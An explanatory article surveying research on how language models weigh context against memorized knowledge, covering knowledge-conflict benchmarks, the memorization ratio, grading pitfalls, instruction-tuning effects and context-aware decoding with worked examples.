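# Training and decoding methods that tune a language model's reliance on context versus memory

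## What counts as relying on the context rather than on memory?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. It can draw on two sources to answer a factual question. One is the context, the text it receives when it is used, such as a user's message, a document or the output of another program. The other is its memory, which is what it learned in training and stored in its weights, the numbers inside the network. Researchers also call this parametric knowledge, or the prior. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from context that is newer or more specific than its training data.

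The context and the model's memory often agree. When they disagree, researchers can shift the model's reliance toward one or the other by changing the rule for choosing the next word, adjusting the network's internal signals while it runs, or training the model further. Judging any of these methods requires a way to tell which source an answer came from and a view about which source it should have come from.

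Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of a question about whom the US fought in the First World War. The original passage says the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the model answers Germany. When the researchers replace "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan" and ask again, the model still answers Germany, which is historically correct but wrong according to the passage.

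### How a model arrives at "Germany"

The model does not look the answer up in either source. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, the probability of token t is

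$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

Here z_t is the logit of token t, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new scores, and repeats until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding is simple and needs little compute, but according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) it can discard a better sequence early on because it never revisits a choice.

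Suppose each country's name is a single token, T is 1, and without any passage the model gives Germany a logit of 6, Japan 3 and Taiwan 0, with everything else too low to matter. Softmax turns these into about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. Suppose that adding the altered passage to the prompt changes the logits to 4 for Germany, 1 for Japan and 3 for Taiwan, so the probabilities become 70.5%, 3.5% and 26%. Greedy decoding gives Germany both times, but the passage cuts Germany's lead over Taiwan from 6 to 1, and a sampling decoder would now answer Taiwan about one time in four. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes neither.

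A model can rely on the context to varying degrees, but a greedy answer shows only which candidate scored highest. A modest change to the scores can therefore flip the answer.

### Faithful answers and true answers

A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's memory supports another. Contradictions between two documents in one prompt, or within the model's own memory, are separate problems. Context faithfulness means giving the answer the context supports, whether or not the context is true. Robustness means keeping a correct answer when the context is irrelevant, false or adversarial (written to mislead).

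An answer is faithful if it matches the passage and true if it matches the world. With the altered passage, "Taiwan" is faithful but false, and "Germany" is true but unfaithful. With the original passage, "Germany" is both faithful and true. "Japan" is unfaithful and false with either passage.

Even an automatic judge told to grade only against a reference answer can rely on its own memory instead. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave a model a passage of dangerous dental advice, such as using sandpaper for decay and motor oil for pain, and asked whether a toothache can be treated at home without a dentist. The reference answer, based on the passage, was yes, and the model restated the passage. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used as the judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, the judge agreed with human graders at a kappa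 of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1), compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small and the gap moderate, but when the researchers read the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to favour its own memory. Automatic grading may therefore distort results when context and memory conflict, which is what these studies examine. For this reason, the researchers moved most of their tests to multiple choice.

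Researchers also disagree about what a model ought to do. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world changes and a system's knowledge should change with it. In their view, if a relevant passage contains an altered answer, the model should give that answer, and it should use memory only when the passage is irrelevant or missing. This is reasonable if documents are generally newer and better than the model's training data, but it gives the wrong result whenever someone has put a false document in the prompt.

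### Correction, resistance and agreement

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, sort cases by which source is right instead of using a general rule of this kind. The examples below come from their benchmark, TriState-Bench.

| State | Memory | Context | Example | Source to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | wrong | right | The model cannot name who worked out that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium; the passage names Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin | context |
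| Resistance | right | wrong | The model knows the first US president; the passage names John Adams | memory |
| Agreement | right | right | The same question, with a passage that names George Washington | either |

Only correction and resistance require a choice between sources. In agreement, every weighting of the two leads to Washington, so these cases test whether a method damages an answer that both sources already get right. Jiang and colleagues exclude the case where both sources are wrong, because methods that only reweight the two cannot fix it. This case surely occurs in practice, and the best response would be to decline to answer, if the model could tell that both were wrong.

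Correction and resistance can be hard for a model to distinguish because, in both, its memory and the passage give different answers. The cases differ in which answer is true, and neither memory nor the passage is enough to determine that by itself, though there may be clues, such as how plausible the passage is or how confident the model was before reading it. A model that always follows the passage gets every correction case right and every resistance case wrong, while one that always follows its memory does the reverse. A single score for "handling conflicts" therefore depends a good deal on the mix of cases in the test.

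### The memorization ratio

The most common way to measure the balance goes back to Longpre and colleagues. They took questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, had software swap the answer in the passage for another name, date or number, and sorted the new answers into three groups. The model might give the original answer, the substitute, or something else altogether. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

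$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model tested on 100 altered passages gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29. A model that gives the original answer twice, the substitute five times and something else 93 times has the same ratio, 2 / (2 + 5), even though it is nearly useless.

A model can have a low memorization ratio even when a conflict between context and memory disrupts its reading. Longpre and colleagues tested an extractive reader, which can only copy a stretch of the passage, and its ratio was negligible, as expected. Yet on at least 15% of the altered passages, its answer matched neither the new answer in the passage nor the original one. This rose to 27% on news questions unlike those it had trained on. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the passages were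 altered.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether answers are true. Swapping the answer in an accurate passage makes the passage false, so these are in effect resistance cases, and the "memorized" answer that the ratio counts as a failure is the correct one. Longpre and colleagues grant that a model may have good reason to doubt the passage when the substitution is nonsensical (in one, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven). Jiang and colleagues object that NQ-Swap, a benchmark of swapped answers, contains no correction cases. A low ratio on altered passages is good evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the model would give more true answers in use.

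### Exact match and the wordy answer

Sorting answers into groups requires a rule for when an answer matches. The usual rule is exact match (EM), which comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test. An answer matches if it is identical to one of the reference answers once punctuation and articles are removed and, in the standard implementation, capital letters are ignored. The EM score is the percentage of answers that match. People scored only 77.0% when *SQuAD* compared one person's answers with other people's, mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

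Language models that answer in full sentences score far worse. If the reference is "1995" and the model replies that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995, it scores zero on exact match. F1, the usual companion measure, gives partial credit for overlapping words. One of the reply's seven words (not counting "the") is in the reference, and the reference's only word is in the reply, so this correct answer gets an F1 of 0.25.

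The grading method can change results substantially. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded answers to 301 questions by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. The ranking of the systems also changed: with 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, the same model ranked below all ten retrieval-based systems by exact match (33.9%) but above all of them by human judgment (75.8%). *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that this kind of matching often rejects answers that people accept but rarely accepts answers that people reject.

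In studies of conflict, answers worded differently from the expected ones can be wrongly counted as "something else". Longpre and colleagues read 40 answers from this group in their main experiment. Three were the original answer in other words ("the astros" for "the Houston Astros") and five were the substitute ("Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam"), so a fifth of the sample was misclassified. Nineteen were real failures, with answers found in neither the passage nor the reference, such as "the oiled bird", one model's translation of the restaurant name El Pollo Loco.

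Exact match can fail almost entirely for some models. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model trained to follow instructions, replied to nearly everything in complete sentences, and no decoding method they tried got it above 2.83% exact match on the three states combined. They used F1 for that model instead. A method that makes answers longer or shorter can also change exact match without changing which source the model relies on, so comparisons based on exact match alone deserve some suspicion.

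### What did the model believe beforehand?

All of this assumes that the model's memory holds a different answer from the context. If a model has no memory of whom the US fought in 1917, answering "Taiwan" from the altered passage overrides nothing, and a test that counts this as faithfulness under conflict is measuring reading ability. Longpre and colleagues' filter does not rule out such cases, since a model can answer correctly with the original passage by copying from it. This is less of a concern for questions that were in the model's training data.

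Asking a model the question without the context shows whether it already knows the answer. Shaier and colleagues define known knowledge as the questions a model answers correctly with no passage. Each model has to be tested separately, because models know different things. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes a procedure that collects each model's unaided answers and keeps only the questions where they conflict with the passage. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, that left 33% of the questions for Llama2-7B, 27% for Mistral-7B and 15% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Treating every trivia question as a conflict would therefore have been wrong for 67% to 85% of them, depending on the model. On questions about news articles, the procedure left about 80% for all three models.

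A single unaided answer is weak evidence of belief, since a model may guess or agree with whatever the question suggests. Sun and colleagues note that yes/no questions are especially prone to the second problem. They count something as a belief only if the model gives the same answer across several phrasings and also rejects the alternative, and they treat the result as a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues ask three versions of each question, check the greedy answer and then draw several random samples to see whether it is stable. Facts the model gets right on all three versions go into the resistance and agreement sets, facts it misses on all three go into the correction set, and the rest are discarded. Across four models, the share of facts missed on all three versions ranged from 11.1% to 20.3%. This method excludes half-known facts, which may be where a document is most often useful.

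### Uses that want opposite behavior

Even with a perfect measure, the right balance would depend on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract with a 45-day notice period wants to read "45 days", however many 30-day clauses the model saw in training. But if someone pastes in a rumor and asks whether it is true, an answer based only on the context would just repeat the rumor. Other tasks need both sources, such as comparing a new article with established knowledge, where a helpful reply gives the answer from each and explains why they differ.

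Sun and colleagues kept the facts fixed and changed the task. In one version the model had to answer from the passage alone, and in another from memory alone, with the passage there as a distraction. Told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory in an implausible way than when the two agreed. Told to use only its memory, it answered with 89.2% accuracy when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Pushing the model towards the context in every case would presumably help with the first task and make the second worse.

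## Why do models ignore or follow a document that contradicts them?

Every model has a default balance between context and memory, and much of that default comes from training. Longpre and colleagues trained four sizes of T5, a Google model that reads a text and writes an answer, on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The models ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the individual weights). On altered versions of the training passages, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. The ratio also rose with model size on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. On questions whose answers had not, it was lower but still went up at the largest size.

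Larger models answer from memory more often partly because they know more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorized answers was 0.53 (1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more). Without the false statement in the prompt, Pythia, a family of research models, recalled 13% of the facts at 160 million parameters and 53% at 12 billion, and the smaller Pythia models could not name a single book's author. Their low share of memorized answers on such questions therefore reflects missing knowledge more than trust in the context. The correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which are a fairer test because models above about 1.4 billion parameters know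 most of them. Newer models were also less faithful to the context on ConFiQA, a benchmark of altered passages.

### What unhelpful passages teach

Longpre and colleagues also varied the passages that T5 saw in training. Normally each question came with the passage ranked highest by a retriever, the software that searches for documents. The memorization ratio rose as they substituted passages from further down the ranking, which contained the answer less often. Training on "gold" passages, which people had identified as containing the answer, gave the lowest ratio.

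Training can teach a model to ignore the document. Each step changes the weights to make the reference answer more probable. When the passage contains the answer, copying from it achieves this. When it doesn't, copying increases the error, and the only way to reduce the error is to tie the question directly to its answer in the weights. If the retriever finds the answer for four questions in ten, a model that always copies can get at most those four right, while a model that memorizes can get all ten without checking the passages. Larger models have more room to memorize, which probably explains some of their greater reliance on memory.

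Gold passages are expensive to collect, and most builders of retrieval systems train on whatever the retriever returns. These question-answering models also had only one narrow task, while today's chat models get most of their behavior from a different stage of training.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, can make a model worse at finding information in its context, even though many of those requests come with a document attached. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested eight open models before and after instruction tuning. They hid a sentence, such as a suggestion to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long irrelevant text and asked the models to retrieve it. Most of the models made more errors after tuning.

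The models still had the ability, however. Chat models receive their input in a template, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers, errors fell again. Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 95.8% of the hidden sentence's key words without the template and 92.1% with it. The researchers traced the difference to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. With the template, attention to the user's text fell and attention to the assistant's own text rose. Manually raising attention to the user's text increased recall to 93.8%, but slightly lowered the score on a reading test that also needs arithmetic.

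Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training examples, many of which a model can answer without reading anything closely. They measured the share of each response's attention that went to the user's messages, and counted an example as context-dependent if the share exceeded 0.6. In three popular datasets, 10% to 23% of the instructions met this threshold. The cutoff is arbitrary (at 0.5 the range is 14% to 34%) and attention is a rough proxy for dependence, but context-dependent examples are a minority at both cutoffs.

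As a remedy, they added a special marker to the context-dependent requests during training, then added it at the time of use when the answer should come from the context. They tried this on all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Scores on *SQuAD* rose in every combination, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on the hidden-sentence test came from Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a set of shared chatbot conversations, where recall rose from 34% to 70%. However, the same model's average rating for general helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. Helpfulness ratings fell in three of the nine combinations and rose in the other six.

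These tests measure whether a model finds information in the context. The hidden sentence doesn't contradict the model's memory, so the tests don't show what happens when context and memory conflict.

### Context reliance that rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle conflicts between context and memory at many points during instruction tuning. Their questions came with invented biographies or world events, or with instructions to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word. When they trained Llama2-7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The peak often came well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline.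 The pattern recurred across three model families and three datasets.

The drop in reliance on context does not seem to come from the model learning new facts that contradict the test passages. When Goyal and colleagues removed every example that mentioned a country or capital from Alpaca, another instruction dataset, and tested on capitals, the drop remained. A shortage of examples with a context doesn't seem to explain it either. Reliance still fell when they trained only on the examples that had one, about 30% of the dataset, and even when they trained on *SQuAD*, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

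The drop nearly disappeared when Goyal and colleagues removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context. For example, a passage about Einstein playing the violin is redundant if the model has already memorized that fact. They call an example context-critical when the model needs the passage to answer, as with a passage about someone called Emmy playing the violin.

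They explain the timing with a transformer, the standard design of language models, cut down to one layer. Its input has three tokens: a context c (Bangkok), a subject s (Thailand) and a relation r (capital). The logits for the next token are

$$z = \alpha_c v_c + \alpha_s v_s + \alpha_r v_r$$

Each α is an attention weight, and each v lists the scores a token contributes to the possible answers. When the context conflicts with memory, v_c favors the answer in the context and v_s favors the memorized one, so the outcome depends on whether α_c or α_s is larger.

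Training pulls up the logit of the correct answer with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Say that p starts at 0.05 on context-critical examples and 0.60 on redundant ones. The pulls are 0.95 and 0.40, so the context-critical examples dominate and attention moves to the context. Later p might be 0.95 and 0.80, with pulls of 0.05 and 0.20. Now the redundant examples dominate. In those, the subject token predicts the answer better than the context token does, so further training moves attention back to the subject. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this using the ratio

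$$M_C = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_a}$$

where p_c is the probability of the context's answer and p_a that of the memorized one. This is the memorization ratio turned around, with probabilities in place of counts. They show that M_C is higher after the first training step than before it, and lower again after the second.

The proof covers two steps of a very small model, assumes at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones, and holds the v terms fixed. Llama's average attention to the context did rise and fall during training, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim this shows causation. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, but the filtered models did worse on standard benchmarks, and filtering can't be used on datasets that don't separate the question from its context.

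Changing the mix of training examples can also make a model rely more on context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models instruction-tuned on examples with context attended to it more and relied less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports an extreme case in small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. On bitwise and string operations, longer training prompts made the models depend more on the worked examples, until they were close to guessing when those examples were misleading. This did not happen on a task based on arithmetic modulo 10. The proposed explanation is that a model relies on whichever of context or memory reduces its error more easily, which also fits the results with Longpre's bad passages and Goyal's redundant ones.

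Instruction tuning does not always increase a model's reliance on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared finished models with their untuned versions and found that memorized answers fell by 12.7 points for Alibaba's Qwen3, rose by 20.9 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Ministral-3, and fell by 5.0 for its reasoning version. They left out chat templates to keep the prompts identical, so the numbers may differ in ordinary use, given what Wang and colleagues found about templates.

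### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues found models that often kept their memorized answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the same models both ignored and followed contradicting passages. When they swapped one name in a passage, so that London became the US capital and home of the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington. When they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer, models mostly accepted it. One such passage named Néma as the capital of France and cited a government website. Xie and colleagues kept only facts on which a model gave the same answer with and without its own supporting explanation, so missing knowledge doesn't explain these results. But when a prompt included one passage supporting the memorized answer and one contradicting it, models tended to side with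 memory.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies like these disagree because they measure different situations. When the model has only a single document to rely on, the outcome depends on how coherent the document is. When the model's own answer competes with the document, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions specify a source, they determine the outcome. He also argues that large amounts of evidence override the model's own answer, citing a 2022 experiment by Chen, Zhang and Choi in which the memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% with 50 to 100 passages in the prompt.

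He tested five chat models on 450 questions about films, books and people, each with a one-sentence false claim. The table gives the share of answers that followed the claim. The last column comes from 100 of the questions.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim after the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
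| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The effect of instructions is the best supported part of the account. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only that document, and Sun and colleagues had already shown a similar dependence on the task in GPT-5.2. There is also good evidence that knowledge matters once a model has given its own answer. After answering, Claude accepted 95.3% of false claims about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% about the most-viewed third. The gap was larger for Llama, at 84.6% against 53.8%.

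The effect of coherence was not tested separately, since every claim was a single blunt sentence. Four of the five models accepted nearly all of these claims, which suggests that current chat models don't need a persuasive passage when nothing else in the prompt contradicts the claim. Xie's comparison of swapped names with newly written passages is better evidence, as is Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Even in these results, the effect of coherence is hard to separate from that of the amount of text. Stating the false capital twice instead of once brought the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the claim and the question, raised it from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it in many Qwen3 and Ministral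 models.

The middle column has a different weakness. Its prompt opened with a notice that a new source disagreed, although Jeripity Venkata writes that only the structure of the conversation changed and attributes the drop to the model's memory. The drop could also come from caution prompted by the notice, or from a tendency to stay consistent with the earlier reply, and neither would depend on what the model knows. Resistance rose with a fact's popularity, which suggests that knowledge plays a part but doesn't show how much of the overall drop it explains. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in this condition matched neither answer, so its 53.4% overstates how often it kept its original answer.

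Two models don't fit the predictions. Llama resisted claims about famous subjects even when the claim stood alone, where the account predicts no effect of popularity. Some of that resistance was reasonable. One claim, for example, was that the father of US senator Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC. Gemini accepted almost everything, whether or not it had answered first. Since the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without any document, many of the supposed conflicts involved a wrong belief or hardly any belief.

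Jeripity Venkata's account of earlier work also needs care. He contrasts a 47% rate of sticking to memory, which he credits to Longpre and colleagues, with 96% acceptance in Xie's experiments. Longpre's main results contain no such average, and their ratios range from 1.5% to more than 50% depending on the model and the questions. He also resolves a contradiction between Xie and colleagues and a work he lists under Augenstein, but the identifier he gives for that work belongs to Xie's paper, which reports both results. He warns that GPT-5.5 follows 94.6% of false claims even about well-known facts, but in his table that figure is for obscure facts, and the figure for well-known facts is 71.0%. So the three situations are a useful way to sort experiments, but the evidence that each has its own main cause is uneven.

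### Popularity and phrasing

Researchers can't easily observe how well a model knows a fact, so they use the fame of its subject as a proxy. In 17 of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, memorized answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about more often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such relationship. Its training data, which is not public, may mention even obscure countries often enough for the model to store their capitals firmly, or the word counts used to measure fame may be a poor guide to that data. The false answer in the document also matters. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was more likely to give the substituted answer if it was a famous person, at least on questions close to its training data. When a word had replaced a number or date, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

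The wording of the question is easier to change than any of these factors. After the same false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer 0% of the time when the prompt continued as a question and answer, and 95% of the time when it continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. To measure how far a method shifts a model's reliance on context, researchers therefore need to use identical wording before and after, and ideally test several wordings.

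## How does context-aware decoding work?

Context-aware decoding (CAD) makes a model rely more on a document by changing how the model's scores are turned into a choice of token, without changing its weights or the wording of the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*. In their example, they gave LLaMA, an early Meta model, a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

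A document can change a model's scores without changing its answer, as the passage about Taiwan did when it cut Germany's lead from 6 to 1. CAD measures how far the document moved each score, then moves the score further in the same direction.

### From two distributions to one

CAD runs the model twice to choose each token, once with the context, the question and the text generated so far, and once with the same input without the context. Each run gives a probability for every token t in the vocabulary, written p_c(t) with the context and p_m(t) without it, where m stands for memory.

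The next step is to divide one by the other:

$$r(t) = \frac{p_c(t)}{p_m(t)}$$

A ratio of 4 means the document made the token four times as likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made the token less likely. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the document and the token, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated.

Simply choosing the token with the highest ratio would be a mistake. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000 and is still almost certainly the wrong next word. CAD therefore raises the ratio to a power, the contrast strength α, and multiplies the result by the probability the token had with the context:

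$$\tilde p(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_c(t)\left(\frac{p_c(t)}{p_m(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, makes the new probabilities add up to one. When α is 0, the ratio has no effect and the method is the same as ordinary decoding.

The same rule is simpler in terms of logits. If z_c and z_m are the logits from the two runs, softmax gives p_c(t) = exp(z_c(t))/Z_c and p_m(t) = exp(z_m(t))/Z_m. Substituting these into the formula gives

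$$\tilde p(t) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_c(t) - \alpha\,z_m(t)\big]\cdot\frac{Z_m^{\alpha}}{Z_c^{1+\alpha}}$$

The fraction on the right is the same for every token, so normalizing removes it:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_m\big]$$

The expression in brackets also equals z_m + (1 + α)(z_c − z_m). So CAD starts from the model's scores without the document and adds 1 + α times the change the document causes. Jiang and colleagues call this multiplier τ. At τ = 0 the document has no effect, at τ = 1 the result is ordinary decoding with the document, and CAD always uses a value above 1. CAD amplifies the document's effect whether or not the document is true, and it did poorly in Jiang and colleagues' 2026 tests with false documents.

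Shi and colleagues note that α makes no difference when the context has no bearing on the next token, because the distributions with and without the context are then identical. In practice, irrelevant text usually shifts a model's scores a little, and CAD enlarges those shifts too.

### Counting Argentina's World Cups

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that after reading the document the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5 and "Three" 0.4, and that without the document it gives them 0.8 and 0.1. For simplicity, treat everything else as one token with a probability of 0.1 in both runs. At α = 1 the calculation is:

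| Next token | With the document | Without it | Ratio | Probability × ratio | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.795 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.155 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

"Three" now has a probability of about 0.80 and "Two" about 0.16, so the greedy answer changes from "Two" to "Three". The logit form gives the same result. With the natural logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the score for "Three" is 2 × (−0.916) − (−2.303) = 0.470, and the exponential of 0.470 is 1.6, as in the table.

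"Three" overtakes "Two" at an α of about 0.12, and at 0.5 their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.31. A small α is enough because the document had already brought the two answers close together. If the document had barely changed the scores, the same α could have left "Two" ahead.

The software then adds "Three" to the text in both runs and repeats the process. If the next word is "times", both runs will probably give it a high probability, so the ratio is close to 1 and CAD changes little. CAD mostly affects the few tokens for which the document matters. It works with both sampling and greedy decoding.

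### The original experiments

Shi and colleagues tested eight models. Six were not instruction-tuned, with two sizes each of Meta's OPT, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. The other two were FLAN-T5 models, which are instruction-tuned versions of T5. The researchers set α to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts, because they thought conflicts call for removing more of the model's memory.

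NQ-Swap, one of two tests used to measure conflicts, applies Longpre and colleagues' substitution method to questions from Natural Questions whose answer is a named entity. A response counts as correct if it exactly matches the replacement answer.

MemoTrap uses familiar sayings. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "early" and then begins "Better late than", for which the memorized ending is "never". CAD treats the instruction as the context, so the run without it gets only "Better late than". The probability of "never" should then be close to 1, which makes the contrast between the two runs especially sharp. The prompts involve no document or factual claim, so MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction against a strong habit, not whether it relies on a source's claims.

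The table gives exact match before and after CAD for the larger model in each family. The last column uses the original, unaltered documents.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| OPT-30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

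Shi and colleagues describe LLaMA-30B's result on NQ-Swap as a 2.9-fold improvement, meaning that the score increased by 2.9 times its original value, to 3.9 times that value.

Some of this gain may not come from resolving conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. LLaMA-30B scored only 23.8% on the unaltered documents, where following the passage gives the true answer, and CAD also raised that score by 10 points. CAD may have helped the model use the passage, or answer in a form that exact match accepts. Exact match can't separate these effects.

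CAD added only a few points to the two FLAN-T5 models' scores on the conflict tests. The larger model already scored 73.0 on NQ-Swap without CAD, about twice what LLaMA-30B reached with it. On unaltered questions, CAD lowered the scores from 81.8 to 80.3 for the smaller model and from 85.5 to 82.5 for the larger. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions. Such training could cause a drop under CAD's formula because the document adds little to the probability of an answer the model already knows, while a wrong candidate that the document happens to mention may have a much higher ratio. For example, if the right answer goes from 0.9 without the document to 0.6 with it, and a wrong one goes from 0.05 to 0.3, the formula at α = 1 gives 0.4 for the right answer and 1.8 for the wrong one, so the model prefers the wrong one.

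These results date from 2023 and come mostly from models without instruction tuning. The chat models that Jeripity Venkata tested in 2026 accepted most single false claims with ordinary decoding, so CAD has less to add in that situation.

On summaries, CAD raised all three scores for all eight models on both sets of news articles, CNN-DM and XSUM. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary, while FactKB and BERT-Precision automatically estimate whether the summary agrees with the article. For LLaMA-30B on CNN-DM, ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and FactKB from 76.8 to 87.8. In one example, an obituary of an Irish actor, ordinary decoding added that he was 82, which the article did not mention. The CAD summary kept to his best-known roles and his death in hospital. Even when there is no memorized answer to override, as is often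 the case in summaries, CAD lowers the probability of phrases that would suit almost any article, because the model finds them likely without reading this one.

Shi and colleagues also tested OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The gain on CNN-DM stayed about the same across sizes, while the gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap grew with size. This fits the earlier finding that larger models have more in memory to override. An α of 0.5 improved on ordinary decoding on all three datasets, and higher values helped further only on the conflict tests. Using one α for every token is crude, and later methods choose it token by token.

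### Tests on focused summaries and longer answers

Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments and added query-focused summaries, which cover only the parts of a document that answer a particular question. Across eight models, CAD improved factual-consistency scores, but ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, mostly held steady and sometimes fell. This is weaker than the result of the original experiments, where both kinds of score rose every time. It is still useful, since a summary can contain fewer invented details even if its overlap with the reference stays the same.

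*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) applied CAD to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a more recent instruction-tuned model, on tasks that need longer answers. One task, ASQA, has 948 ambiguous questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, each with several correct answers. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and gave them to the model as short claims. CAD raised the share of correct answers that appeared in the response from 52.5% to 56.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the improvement is probably real but small.

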